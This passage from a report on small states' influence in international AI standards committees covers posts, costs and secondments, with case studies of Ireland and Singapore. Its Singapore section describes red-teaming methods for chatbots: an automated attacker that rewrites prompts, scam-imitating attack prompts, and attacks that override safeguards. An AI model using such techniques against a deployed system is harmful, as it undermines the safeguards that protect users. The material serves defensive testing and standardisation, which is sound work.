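The rules limit how far a country can use this. The experts a P-member appoints act in a personal capacity and do not represent their government. Convenors, project leaders and editors must also set their national positions aside. An expert who pushed a national position too openly would probably lose the group's trust. A Finnish expert may also disagree with the Finnish standards body.

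Expected votes also influence the drafting. CEN-CENELEC advise working-group experts to know the national positions, to reduce the risk that countries reject the draft later. In JTC 21, an expert who hears that Germany and France both dislike a clause has good reason to change it, given the arithmetic above. An objection from Malta alone poses no such risk, so it has to succeed on its technical merits or win support from other countries.

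### Who holds the posts

In November 2024, there were 17 posts for running SC 42 and its working groups, including the chair, the committee manager, and the working groups' convenors and secretariats, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024).

| Country | Posts in SC 42, November 2024 |
|---|---|
| United States, Japan | 3 each |
| United Kingdom, Ireland | 2 each |
| Australia, Canada, China, France, Italy, South Africa, Switzerland | 1 each |

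Small states held three of the 17 posts, or 18%, although they made up about 28% of the P-members on the 2024 list. Ireland had as many posts as the UK. The two small states with posts did respectably, but about nine other small P-members had none.

Editors, who maintain the draft text, were more concentrated by country. In October 2020, SC 42 reappointed editors for 11 projects, including the one that became ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management. Britain had four of the editorships, Germany and France had two each, and China, India and Japan had one each, leaving none for small states. The list covers only part of the committee's work and is six years old, so the distribution may have changed.

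Most of the public argument about leadership concerns China. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute at the University of Sydney, built a dataset from more than two decades of ISO and IEC reports and web pages. It found that China had increased its leadership positions in technical committees five- to 17-fold and become the most active participant in the two organisations. It also found that some Western countries, including the United States, had let their engagement and share of leadership level off or fall.

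The Centre attributes most of the rise to China's economic growth and greater innovation, and does not conclude that China has captured the system. It also finds that European countries have more posts than their innovation output would predict. Multiples like five and 17 depend heavily on how few posts China had at the start. In SC 42, China had one of the 17 posts. For a small European state, Europe's strong position overall may matter more than China's rise, because it suggests that habit and organisation still bring posts that research spending alone would not.

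The chair of SC 42 has no vote but judges when there is consensus, and the post will soon come free. ISO lists the current chair, an American, as serving until the end of 2027, and nobody may chair the same committee for more than nine years in total. The 2026 *Directives* encourage secretariats to consider chairs from other countries and let committees appoint vice-chairs. The American secretariat still nominates the chair, and the P-members of the parent committee, JTC 1, approve the nomination by a two-thirds vote.

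### Who is missing, and what a seat costs

The meeting document from JTC 1's May 2026 plenary in São Paulo lists 25 P-members (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). Six are small states: Austria, Finland, Ireland, Luxembourg, Singapore and Switzerland. The list includes only one O-member, Peru, so it probably shows who attended rather than all members. Norway, Denmark, Estonia and Slovenia are not on it, nor is any Caribbean or Pacific country. The only African countries listed are Nigeria and South Africa, neither of which is a small state.

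SC 42 is a different committee with more members, and it reports that developing countries make up more than a third of its national bodies. That share is a poor measure of small states' membership, because developing countries include large ones such as Nigeria, which has over 200 million people.

Europe has fewer gaps in its formal membership, since every EEA country except Liechtenstein has its own vote in CEN and CENELEC. But according to the ITU's report, JTC 21 has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, so as many as 13 of the 34 members could have no expert on the committee. Those countries still vote on the finished drafts and usually have to implement the adopted standards.

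Money probably explains many of these absences, though the minimum needed to keep a seat in SC 42 is modest. A P-member has to vote on proposals, enquiry drafts and final drafts, and it risks its status if it misses two committee meetings in a row and has no expert on any project. Remote attendance counts, and half of the roughly 250 people at SC 42's plenaries join online, so a country can stay a P-member without paying for travel. If a P-member fails to vote and does not respond satisfactorily to a reminder within four weeks, ISO and IEC downgrade it to O-member, and it cannot ask for its place back for a year.

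Voting takes a fair amount of work. SC 42 added 17 projects in the year to September 2025 and had 61 under way. An official who wants to vote sensibly on all of them, rather than just copy a larger neighbour, has to find people who understand each subject.

Taking part in drafting costs much more, mostly in salaries. If an expert spends one day a week on a single working group for 45 weeks a year and attends two five-day plenaries, that takes 55 days, or a quarter of a working year, and a project can easily last three years. SC 42 has five working groups and six active joint groups with other committees. Covering all 11 at the same rate would take more than two full-time people, not counting travel. Recent plenaries were in Seoul, Versailles and Delhi, so travel is expensive for almost everyone at some point, and most of all for Pacific islands.

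The burden of sending experts falls unevenly. SC 42 has more than 800 experts, about 16 for each P-member, although some come from liaison organisations. Large companies pay for many of them. According to accounts cited by the United States Studies Centre, China has offered companies subsidies or tax credits for sending experts or submitting proposals. The Centre wants Australia and the United States to make standards work count towards research tax credits. A tax credit is less useful to a country like Cabo Verde, which has few companies with AI engineers to send.

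Even rich small states join only some committees. *Participation in international standardisation*, from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, lists the country as a participating member of eight JTC 1 subcommittees, including SC 42. JTC 1 had 19 in May 2026.

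## Getting experts into drafting posts

Most of SC 42's 800 or so experts comment on drafts that other people wrote. A few dozen hold posts running meetings, editing the drafts or managing the paperwork. If a country can send only two or three people, getting one of them into such a post is probably the best use of its money, but the rules do not allow office-holders simply to write in what their country wants.

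### What each post can do to a text

Suppose a working group is drafting guidance on human oversight of AI. Estonia wants the guidance to cover small offices where the person who runs the system is also the only one checking it, so its standards body sends in a comment with proposed wording.

The committee's secretariat has four weeks to compile all the comments on the draft and propose whether to discuss them in the working group, circulate a revised draft, or move on to the enquiry ballot. If it proposes skipping the discussion, two member countries can force a discussion by objecting. The secretariat also draws up the agenda for the committee's meetings, writes the minutes and can propose cancelling a project that is running late.

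The project leader manages the draft until publication and normally leads the working group's discussion. The editor then makes the agreed changes. Under the 2026 ISO/IEC rules, the project leader can do both jobs. In practice, whoever edits the draft usually goes through the comments beforehand and suggests an answer to each, so the other experts mostly react to those suggestions. If the answer is "accept in principle", the editor chooses the wording, and a paragraph proposed by Estonia may end up as half a sentence in a note.

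The group decides by consensus, and in meetings the convenor usually judges when it has been reached. The convenor also passes the group's recommendations to the committee. A convenor can invite an outside expert to up to two meetings, propose skipping the committee draft, and report experts who never take part. ISO or IEC can then remove those experts, and their country cannot reappoint them to the group for a year.

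If the group turns Estonia down and Estonia keeps objecting, the committee's leaders decide whether the objection blocks consensus. To block consensus, it has to come from an "important part of the concerned interest", which the leaders interpret case by case. A lone objection from a country of 1.4 million people could easily fail that test. The leaders would then record it and continue, and Estonia could appeal.

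An Estonian editor could not settle the matter in Estonia's favour either. Secretariats and the people who lead the drafting must set national positions aside, and an editor must also follow the group's instructions. But an office-holder hears every objection early and understands why earlier attempts at a clause failed. The editor also writes the many sentences that nobody disputes. ISO and IEC recommend that experts tell their national bodies about the opinions in the group, so an Estonian editor may properly share some of this knowledge with Estonia's national body.

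A convenor's neutrality is hard to police, because a biased summary of a discussion looks much like an honest one. The committee chair may not serve as a national delegate in the same committee, but the clause on convenors contains no such ban. The main check on convenors is reappointment. They serve terms of up to three years, with no limit on the number of terms, but since October 2026 the committee has had to issue a call of at least six weeks for other candidates before each renewal. If several come forward, the committee chooses. ISO (2026) presents the change as a way to make appointments clearer and faster, but the change also gives small countries a regular chance to compete for posts that one person may have held for years.

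### Ireland and the trustworthiness group

Ireland, with a little over five million people, has the strongest record of any small state in SC 42. David Filip, an expert from the Irish delegation, convened the trustworthiness study group that the committee started with in 2018, then the permanent group that replaced it, working group 3 (WG 3). NSAI, the Irish standards body, also supplied three successive secretaries for WG 3, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's list of past and present officers.

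Ireland still holds both posts. SC 42 reappointed Filip in October 2024 for 2025 to 2027, and NSAI's *Annual Report 2025* lists the convenorship and the secretariat among its experts' current roles.

WG 3 had published ten documents by October 2024, according to Filip (2024), in *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report*.

| Document | Subject | Type |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24028:2020 | Overview of trustworthiness in AI | Technical Report |
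| ISO/IEC TR 24027:2021 | Bias in AI systems and AI-aided decisions | Technical Report |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2021 | Robustness of neural networks: overview | Technical Report |
| ISO/IEC TR 24368:2022 | Ethical and societal concerns | Technical Report |
| ISO/IEC 23894:2023 | Guidance on risk management | Standard |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023 | Robustness of neural networks: formal (mathematical) methods | Standard |
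| ISO/IEC 25059:2023 | Quality model for AI systems | Standard |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | Functional safety and AI systems | Technical Report |
| ISO/IEC TS 25058:2024 | Guidance on evaluating the quality of AI systems | Technical Specification |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024 | Controllability of automated AI systems | Technical Specification |

Half of these are Technical Reports, which are not allowed to contain requirements or even recommendations. So the group has probably done more to settle what engineers mean by words like "bias" and "robustness" than to tell companies what to do.

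Irish influence is hard to find in the texts themselves. None of the nine people who edited the ten documents was from Ireland. They came from countries including Canada, China, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden and the UK. Irish experts may have proposed clauses, but the list of editors is no evidence that Ireland wrote more than other countries did.

Ireland's role is easier to see in the group's programme of work. At the October 2024 meeting in Versailles, Filip's report ended with the group's recommendations to the full committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. The group wanted to ballot two new projects, one on assessing the reliability of AI systems and one on a template for documenting their ethical implications. It also asked for more time on two existing projects and a formal link with ISO's committee on graphical symbols. SC 42 approved all of this the same week, although Australia, the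 UK and the United States objected to the reliability ballot, and Germany and the UK to the ethics one. The group held back three other ideas, including one on watermarking, because they needed more work.

So the committee tends to accept what the group recommends, even when large members object. It is less clear how much of this is due to the convenor. The ideas for the ethics template and for watermarking came from a planning subgroup with two other leaders, and a different convenor might well have forwarded the same list.

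The Versailles papers also show how a small change of wording can matter. WG 3 was working on a standard for AI-enhanced nudging, meaning systems that steer people's choices. The original scope mentioned "processes for self-assessment or/and third-party audits". The new scope left this out, on the grounds that a standard should stay neutral about who checks compliance. The report lists the revision as editorial, and the reason is normal in ISO. But a consumer organisation that had hoped for an audit process might have called the change substantive, and would have needed someone in the group to notice it.

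Ireland's best claim to have led the drafting of an AI standard concerns ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management systems. NSAI lists the project editor, Marta Janczarski, among its experts. She was a Canadian expert when SC 42 chose her, according to RegHorizon's short biography, *Marta Janczarski*, and joined Ireland's national committee in 2021, according to NSAI's *Annual Report 2021*. Ireland appears to have gained the editorship of the best-known AI standard because the editor changed delegations.

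Janczarski now also convenes WG 1, on foundational standards, for 2025 to 2027, succeeding a Canadian. Ireland therefore convenes two of SC 42's five working groups, as well as a newer joint group on AI with ISO's committee on financial services. NSAI has worked at this for years, hosting SC 42 in Dublin in 2019 and, according to its *Annual Report 2024*, JTC 21, the European AI committee, in February 2024. After the 2019 meeting, NSAI (2021) wrote that Ireland had a "prominent seat at the table". That is a fair description of the posts, but the evidence that Ireland changed the content of the standards is much weaker.

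### Switzerland, Denmark, Austria and Luxembourg

Switzerland's post is narrower. In October 2024, SC 42 set up a joint working group with CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment, which writes the rules for testing, auditing and certification. Martina Paul of Switzerland became SC 42's co-convenor, alongside an Australian from CASCO. The group has one project, ISO/IEC 42007, a framework for people who design certification schemes for AI systems.

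This is a sensible place for Switzerland to invest. Its vote cannot decide whether a European AI Act standard passes, but an international guide to certification schemes could influence certifiers in many countries, including European ones, depending on who uses it. The post shows only that other members trusted a Swiss expert to help run the work.

Denmark's role is closer to the law. Its standards body, Danish Standards, has supplied the secretariat of JTC 21 since CEN and CENELEC set up the committee in 2021, while the first chair was a German, Sebastian Hallensleben. The secretariat manages the committee's documents, meetings and timetable, so Danish Standards learns early where the disputes are and deals regularly with the European Commission. But it must stay neutral, and the programme it manages has missed its deadlines. No published record ties a particular clause to Denmark, whose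 population of about six million gives it little weight in CEN's population count.

Unlike Denmark and Switzerland, Austria has a project editor in SC 42. Rania Wazir edits ISO/IEC 12792, which sets out a common way of classifying information about AI systems for transparency. SC 42 put the enquiry draft to a ballot in parallel with CEN, so the wording she maintains can become both the international and the European text.

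Small states rarely hold editorships in SC 42, though Austria is an exception. In 2020, they held none of the 11 editorships that the committee renewed. By October 2024 the list had grown to 27, and they held one.

| Country | Editors and co-editors reappointed by SC 42, October 2024 |
|---|---|
| Germany, Japan, United Kingdom | 4 each |
| South Korea | 3 |
| Canada, China, India, United States | 2 each |
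| Australia, Austria, France, Sweden | 1 each |

Counting Sweden, whose population is just above the ten-million cutoff, would bring the number of editors from small states to two. Small states do better with convenorships and secretariats, possibly because those posts mostly require organisation and patience, while an editor needs deep knowledge of one technical subject and someone willing to pay for months of writing. The list covers only reappointments, so it may miss newer editors.

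From 2021 to 2026, a Luxembourg expert was convenor of WG 13, which deals with trustworthiness across information technology and reports directly to SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1. JTC 1 lists 124 registered members from 20 countries in the group. Luxembourg also supplied two of the five representatives SC 42 named in 2024 to MLCommons, the AI benchmarking consortium.

### Lending officials to other institutions

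Governments can also place people through secondment, which means temporarily lending an official to another organisation. The European Commission has the most developed scheme. Under its 2008 rules, the home employer keeps paying the salary and the Commission normally adds a daily allowance for living costs. A secondment initially lasts six months to two years, and the Commission can renew it up to a total of four years, or six in exceptional cases.

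The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, takes seconded experts. This is especially useful for Norway and Iceland, which can send experts through the European Economic Area but have no vote on EU law. Because there are no harmonised standards yet for the most capable models, the Office's own guidance matters more, so a seconded engineer may learn more there than on a standards committee.

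Exchanges between AI safety institutes are less regular. When the UK and the United States signed an agreement on AI testing in April 2024, for example, they planned to explore staff exchanges. Standards committees rarely use the word "secondment", but the arrangement is similar. The employer or the national standards body keeps paying someone who spends part of the week on committee work.

Research on the European Commission suggests that seconded experts do not look after the interests of the governments that send them. *The Compound Machinery of Government*, a 2008 article by Jarle Trondal, Caspar van den Berg and Semin Suvarierol, draws on a survey and interviews with current and former secondees about how they made decisions. They described themselves as guided mainly by the Commission department they worked in and by their professional knowledge, together with a European outlook that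 mostly faded after they went home. The researchers attributed this pattern to the experts' position in the organisation at the time.

Zuzana Murdoch, with Trondal and others, later surveyed several hundred secondees and reached broadly similar conclusions. These studies all rely on what officials reported about themselves, and an official who had quietly favoured the home ministry would have good reason not to report it. The studies also cover the whole Commission and predate the AI Office.

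If the findings hold, a small state gains little from a secondment while the official is away and should judge it by what the official knows on returning. A ministry with two people working on AI also loses one of them for two years. A secondment therefore makes little sense unless a job that uses the experience is waiting for the official.

### Nominated experts

Some expert bodies collect the evidence that standards writers use but don't write standards themselves. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has an advisory panel to which governments nominate members. Thirty countries did so for the first full edition in January 2025, including Ireland, New Zealand, Singapore and Switzerland. Panel members comment on drafts and can point out a missing study or a badly explained risk, but the writers have the final say over the content.

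The General Assembly created the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 with 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Candidates apply through an open call, the Secretary-General recommends a list, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality, so the United States and Estonia can each have at most two. That is a much better ratio than a small state gets in any standards committee, but the panel's reports must be "non-prescriptive", and it has no power over the text of a standard.

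Nominating an expert to a drafting post costs a government very little. It may be a reasonable start for a state that cannot afford committee work, provided the expert also talks to the national standards body, which in many countries belongs to a different ministry.

### Who helps to pay

In Europe, the main scheme for individual experts in digital standards has been StandICT.eu, which is paid for with EU research funding. It awards small fellowships through open calls to people who work on standards, including AI standards. Academics and independent consultants can apply without the backing of a national standards body. Each grant covers a specific contribution over some months, which suits someone who wants to submit comments or attend a few meetings, but an editor who has to stay until publication needs longer support.

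ISO runs training for developing countries and pays some travel costs. It also has a system called twinning, in which an experienced member shares a post or committee membership with a less experienced one, for example as convenor and co-convenor from different countries. The twinning policy was part of the *Directives* until 2026. The new edition drops it, and ISO now keeps the rules in separate guidance. They still apply, but a national body that reads only the *Directives* will no longer see them.

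Twinning could in principle help a country like Cabo Verde more than a travel grant would, because the partner already knows how the committee works, but neither replaces the employer who pays the expert's salary.

### How it goes wrong

Small delegations get spread too thin. In 2023, Luxembourg had 22 delegates for SC 42's 29 projects, according to Portail Qualité, a government website. That was a remarkable number for a country its size, but still less than one delegate per project. The committee's list has since grown to 61 projects.

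Ireland's national AI committee has 46 members, who follow both SC 42 and JTC 21. Even so, NSAI uses what it calls a default voting policy to make sure every ballot gets an answer. The figure of 46 may be out of date, because every number in NSAI's membership table is identical in the 2024 and 2025 reports.

Other countries abstain. In 2024, SC 42 held a final ballot on a Technical Specification on reducing bias and a separate vote on whether to start a project on the risks of generative AI. In each, 11 of the 40 countries that replied abstained. Some may have had no opinion, and others may have had nobody who had read the papers.

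A small country with one good specialist could probably do more in a group with few contributors than in a crowded one, simply by submitting text. WG 3 held 41 teleconferences between its April and October 2024 plenaries. It cancelled two meetings on the robustness of neural networks because nobody had sent in enough material, and Filip's report included a request for more engagement from experts.

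A country can also lose posts when the people holding them leave or its membership ends. In a case from outside AI, the American standards body ended its membership of ISO's committee on standards for commerce and administration in June 2025. ISO's system automatically removed Jim Wilson from his posts as convenor, which he held through that body. ISO/TC 154's *Appointment of Mr. Jim Wilson from OAGi as WG7 convener* (2025) records that he got them back through a liaison organisation. A small state that let its membership lapse for a year to save money would risk the same, and might not have a liaison organisation to turn to.

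A convenor who changes jobs or retires leaves a similar gap. The committee then issues an open call, and the country that held the post has no right to name the successor. An acting convenor can serve for at most six months. SC 42's parent committee now requires its subcommittees to submit a succession plan every November (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025). An Irish expert convened the group that worked on this issue. In WG 3, Ireland has handled succession well for the secretary, a post three people have held, but it has not yet had to replace the convenor.

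An expert who represents a small state may work for a foreign company. An undated biography from CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection, describes Filip as chair of Ireland's national AI committee, head of its delegations to both SC 42 and JTC 21, and a senior director for standards at Huawei, the Chinese technology company. He joined Huawei in January 2021 as a strategist for ISO/IEC work, after running standards activities at a research centre in Dublin and at the University of Limerick.

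Nothing in WG 3's published papers suggests that he favoured Huawei or Ireland, and the rules allow companies to pay convenors. The arrangement also benefits a small country, which gets an experienced convenor without paying the salary. But it makes the post weaker evidence of national influence, because the convenorship could be credited to Ireland or to Huawei, depending on whether posts are counted by country or by employer. Ireland's position also depends on Huawei's staffing decisions.

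Smaller firms have interests too. Arnault Ioualalen, who edits the series on the robustness of neural networks for France, co-founded and runs Numalis, a company in Montpellier that makes software for checking robustness with formal methods. His biography in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions* discloses this. One standard in the series covers those methods. People who know a technique well enough to write a standard about it often sell it. A large country can balance them with other experts, but a small one may have nobody else to send. It could at least publish its delegates' employers and fund university researchers whom no company will pay for.

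### An illustrative budget

The following is a made-up budget for a rich small state that wants to hold one drafting post and follow a few other projects. It assumes 45 working weeks, a cost of €500 a day including overheads, and two five-day plenaries a year. Real salaries and travel costs vary widely.

| Item | Days a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator for ballots and the national committee, two days a week | 90 | €45,000 |
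| Editor or convenor, two days a week plus plenaries | 100 | €50,000 |
| Two experts on other projects, one day a week each plus plenaries | 110 | €55,000 |
| Working-group secretary, one day a week | 45 | €22,500 |
| Travel to two plenaries for three people, at €2,500 a trip | – | €15,000 |
| Total | 345 | €187,500 |

This comes to about one and a half full-time people, or roughly €560,000 over a three-year project. A convenor's time allowance is tight. If WG 3's 41 teleconferences in half a year are typical, and each takes half a day with preparation, the calls alone take up about 41 of the 100 days a year.

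Travel is only 8% of the total, so a scheme that pays for flights leaves most of the cost uncovered. A €5,000 grant would pay for ten days of work at this rate. If money ran short, the state could drop the secretary and the two extra experts and send only the editor to plenaries. It would then spend about €100,000 a year and still have someone present when the group writes the text. For every other project, it would have to rely on the coordinator's reading of the ballot papers.

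## Specialising in one subject: Singapore and the testing of generative AI

Singapore has about six million people and no company that builds frontier models. Since 2022 its government has focused on how to test AI systems that others build, and in 2025 it took that work to SC 42. Few small states have such a full public record of trying to shape an AI safety standard.

### From a toolkit to a proposal

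IMDA, the Singapore regulator, released the first version of AI Verify in 2022. Companies can use this voluntary framework to check an AI system against 11 governance principles, according to the AI Verify Foundation. The software that followed ran statistical tests of fairness, robustness and explainability. These tests suited older kinds of AI, such as a system that sorts loan applications, where a tester can compare the output with a known answer.

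In 2023 IMDA moved the work into a new non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, and invited companies to join. TechNode Global reported that seven "premier" members would guide its strategy: IMDA, Aicadium (an AI centre belonging to the Singapore investor Temasek), Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce. The last five were American technology firms, which brought engineers and possible users, but their role also makes it harder to tell Singapore's preferences from theirs.

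IMDA also published "crosswalks", tables that match each AI Verify check to its equivalent in another framework or standard. One covers the risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency, and another covers ISO/IEC 42001. AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* includes a statement from the chair of SC 42 welcoming the ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk. Crosswalks suit a small country well because they let companies use its tool without abandoning a larger country's framework.

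Chatbots needed different tests because they write free text, and a question may have many acceptable answers. In 2024 IMDA and the foundation released Project Moonshot, free software for benchmarking and red teaming. In benchmarking, a tester gives a system a fixed set of prompts (the text a user types in) and scores its answers. In red teaming, people or programs try to make the system misbehave, changing their approach as they go.

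Singapore's next choice, probably its most important, was to test finished AI products. Most work on AI testing concentrated on foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build products. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives two reasons for testing the products. A hospital can tolerate fewer errors from AI than a shop can from a chatbot, and connecting a model to an organisation's own data and systems creates more places for something to go wrong. The choice also suited Singapore because it had no frontier developer, but its airports, banks and hospitals were already using these products.

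In February 2025 the foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The pilot paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations from ten industries that were using generative AI, according to PR Newswire. Testing ran from March to May.

One of the 17 was Changi Airport, whose chatbot AskMax answers travellers' questions about check-in, transit and shops. The firm Prism Eval tested AskMax with an automated attacker. The attacker sent a prompt, a language model rated how misleading or unsafe the reply was, and the attacker then rewrote the prompt and sent the new version.

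Another was CheckMate, a volunteer service that checks suspected scams on WhatsApp. The British firm Advai began with public sets of attack prompts, including 300 from one collection and 100 from another, and then wrote 386 of its own that imitated scammers' tricks. According to IMDA, the public sets gave broad coverage, but testers needed the tailored prompts to find weaknesses specific to CheckMate.

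AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) reports that participants in the tests wanted industry standards on what to test and how, a way to accredit testers, and more automation. IMDA published a draft testing guide, the Starter Kit, on 29 May 2025, the month the tests ended. More than 60 companies commented on it, and version 1.0 appeared in January 2026.

The pilot continued as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a standing scheme that matches companies with testers. According to Roy Choudhury (2026), in *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*, it tested 30 applications from 14 sectors between February 2025 and May 2026. The pilot began in February 2025, so the count probably includes its 17 cases. If so, the scheme added about 13 in the following year, a modest number on which to base international guidance.

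### What the Starter Kit asks of a tester

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is for applications built on large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots. A company decides which of five common risks matter for its product: invented or inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and vulnerability to prompts designed to override its safeguards. The company then sets its own pass mark. IMDA declined to set a single pass mark because a tool for medical diagnosis has to be more accurate than one for general enquiries.

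The company then tests the application the way a user would, and afterwards examines its internal parts. The second step matters even when the first goes well, because an application may give the right answer after looking up the wrong documents, and would then probably fail when the question changes slightly.

A benchmark in the kit has three parts: the prompts, a measure such as the percentage of correct answers, and an evaluator to score the answers. The evaluator can be a simple rule, a human or another language model. Model evaluators are convenient and can judge large numbers of open-ended answers, but they can be inconsistent or favour longer answers, so IMDA wants experts to check a sample. It suggests a minimum of 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Testers should also repeat the tests, because the same prompt can produce a safe reply in one run and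 an unsafe reply in another.

A footnote in the kit appears to be wrong in stating that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts. If each prompt fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* prompts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.0001 and *n* = 10,000, that chance is only about 63%, and reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts. The footnote's figure would be about right for a failure rate of 0.1%. The error doesn't undermine the kit's advice that rare failures are impractical to find by brute force, but review by many national bodies can catch mistakes of this kind.

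### The proposal at ISO and IEC

Singapore's proposal is ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, the eighth part of a series on testing AI. ISO's public page does not name the proposer, so the main evidence that it was Singapore is the country's own statement, EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), which IMDA issued jointly with Enterprise Singapore, the agency responsible for standards. The text of the proposal, which the British standards body BSI published as *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, is consistent with the claim, since one of the two testing tools it names is Moonshot.

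The vote on the proposal closed on 10 June 2025, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, the record kept by Serbia's standards body, ISS. The project started on 12 September 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, the record kept by Germany's standards body, DIN.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Singapore launches the assurance pilot |
| By mid-April 2025 | SC 42's vote on the proposal opens (inferred from the shortest voting period) |
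| 29 May 2025 | IMDA publishes the draft Starter Kit |
| 10 June 2025 | The vote closes |
| 12 September 2025 | The project starts |
| January 2026 | IMDA publishes Starter Kit 1.0 |
| 20–24 April 2026 | Singapore hosts SC 42's plenary and publicises the proposal |
| July 2026 | The project is still an "approved work item" |

IMDA was probably working on the Starter Kit and the proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8 at the same time, although EnterpriseSG's statement describes the standard as building on the kit. A proposal vote lasts at least eight weeks, so countries must have had the proposal by mid-April, six weeks before the public saw a draft of the kit. The proposal also mentions joint tests that AI safety institutes ran in February 2025, so it was finished between February and April, when the pilot had barely started. Neither document can have drawn much on the pilot's results at that stage.

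SC 42's members had accepted the project long before the plenary, though the April 2026 publicity could also give the impression that the idea was new. Hosting brought Singapore attention, with more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts in the city, and a chance to train its neighbours. IMDA, Enterprise Singapore and the American standards institute, ANSI, ran a workshop on AI standards for Southeast Asian countries. ISO held another for standards bodies and policymakers from 15 countries.

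IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, told the plenary that standard-setting "cannot afford to move at a glacial pace" (Galvez, 2026, *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework*). Singapore's own project was moving at about the usual speed. In June 2026 ISO listed it at stage 20.00, the stage at which a committee registers a new project, and reported that a working group had prepared a draft. In July, Germany's record still listed it as an approved work item. The experts must finish the draft before its single ballot.

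### What the specification will cover

The scope is prompt-based text-to-text systems that use generative AI, in which a person types something in and the system writes something back. This includes chatbots, summarising tools and programs that write code, but not image generators or voice assistants.

For these systems, the document will cover "quality assessment", which the proposal defines as including safety. It is meant to explain benchmarking and red teaming, describe the strengths and limits of each, and give guidance on analysing and documenting the results. The red teaming covers only attacks made through prompts, so it leaves out data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data, and model inversion, which tries to reconstruct that data from the model.

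The proposal also rules out setting numbers, such as a minimum number of prompts. This probably made it easier for countries to accept, because they could support the project without first agreeing on how much testing is enough, but it also limits what the specification can settle.

| | Starter Kit 1.0 | Proposal for ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester examines | Applications built on language models | Text-to-text systems that use generative AI |
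| Main methods | Benchmarking and red teaming | The same |
| Risks named | Inaccuracy, bias, undesirable content, data leaks, hostile prompts | Hallucination, toxicity, misinformation, bias, disclosure of sensitive data |
| Red teaming | Hostile and harmless probing | Hostile prompts |
| Number of prompts | 30–50 or 100–200 as a minimum | None set |
| Tests of internal parts | Yes | Not mentioned |
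| Recommended benchmarks | A list, with several still in development | None |

Both documents call for testing whole systems, pair the same two methods, share a list of risks, and address how testers interpret results. The proposal omits the most specific parts of the kit, including its sample sizes and its benchmarks for Singapore's laws and facts. Many others were also doing what the two documents have in common. BSI's text describes the combination of methods as normal practice at AI safety institutes and cites a red-teaming guide from Japan. The resemblance shows that Singapore proposed something close to its own practice, but not that the practice was distinctively Singapore's.

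Two other projects overlap with much of Singapore's proposal. ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 deals with red teaming for all kinds of AI systems. According to ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, its scope runs from choosing objectives and attack methods to reporting the findings. SC 42 registered that project on 15 April 2025, when the proposal for part 8 was probably out for voting. ISO/IEC 23282 covers the evaluation of systems that process human language, including those covered by Singapore's proposal.

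Under the proposal, Part 8 would address this overlap by relying on ISO/IEC 23282 wherever possible and concentrating on the gaps. JWG 5, the joint group that works on language processing, helps to coordinate the texts. Part 8 will therefore probably connect the other methods, explaining how a company with a chatbot can use them together. EnterpriseSG describes Part 8 as the first international standard of its kind, which is true only on a narrow reading.

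This dependence is also a practical risk. Part 7 was still an approved work item in August 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*. If its definition of red teaming changes late, the group writing part 8 will have to change its own text or explain the difference. But part 2, the general overview, was published as a 34-page Technical Specification in November 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2* (2025).

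### Two laboratories, one chatbot

Suppose two laboratories red-team the same chatbot with the same 200 hostile prompts and agree completely on what counts as an unsafe reply. The chatbot has a 4% chance of replying unsafely each time it receives one of the prompts.

Laboratory A tries each prompt once, gets about 8 unsafe replies out of 200, and reports a failure rate of 4%. Laboratory B expects a real attacker to keep trying, so it tries each prompt ten times and counts a prompt as successful if any attempt gets an unsafe reply. The chance of that is 1 − 0.96^10, or about 34%, so B reports that about 67 of the 200 prompts succeeded.

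A buyer who sees 4% in one report and 34% in another would probably conclude that they describe different products. The buyer can't convert one figure into the other either, because that depends on how failures are spread across the prompts, which neither headline figure shows. If 8 of the prompts always worked and the other 192 never did, B would also have reported 4%.

Real laboratories differ in more ways than this. They write their own prompts, and some hold long conversations while others send single messages. Some judge harm as yes or no and others on a scale from one to five, and the judge may be a human or a language model. The Starter Kit allows all of these methods. If A's judge were a model that missed a quarter of unsafe replies, A's measured rate would fall from 4% to 3% with no change in the chatbot.

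Chance also adds uncertainty. With 8 failures in 200 single attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 2% to 8%. A third laboratory that followed A's method exactly and found a 7% failure rate would have little reason to call the chatbot worse.

A specification could fix much of this without setting any numbers, by requiring laboratories to report how many times they tried each prompt, what they counted as a success, who judged the replies and how uncertain the result is. The buyer could then see that A and B had measured different things. The two figures would be directly comparable only if the laboratories used the same prompts and the same number of attempts, which the proposal does not plan to require. The proposal promises comparable results, but it would probably achieve this only for the reports, not the scores.

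### Has Singapore shaped the standard?

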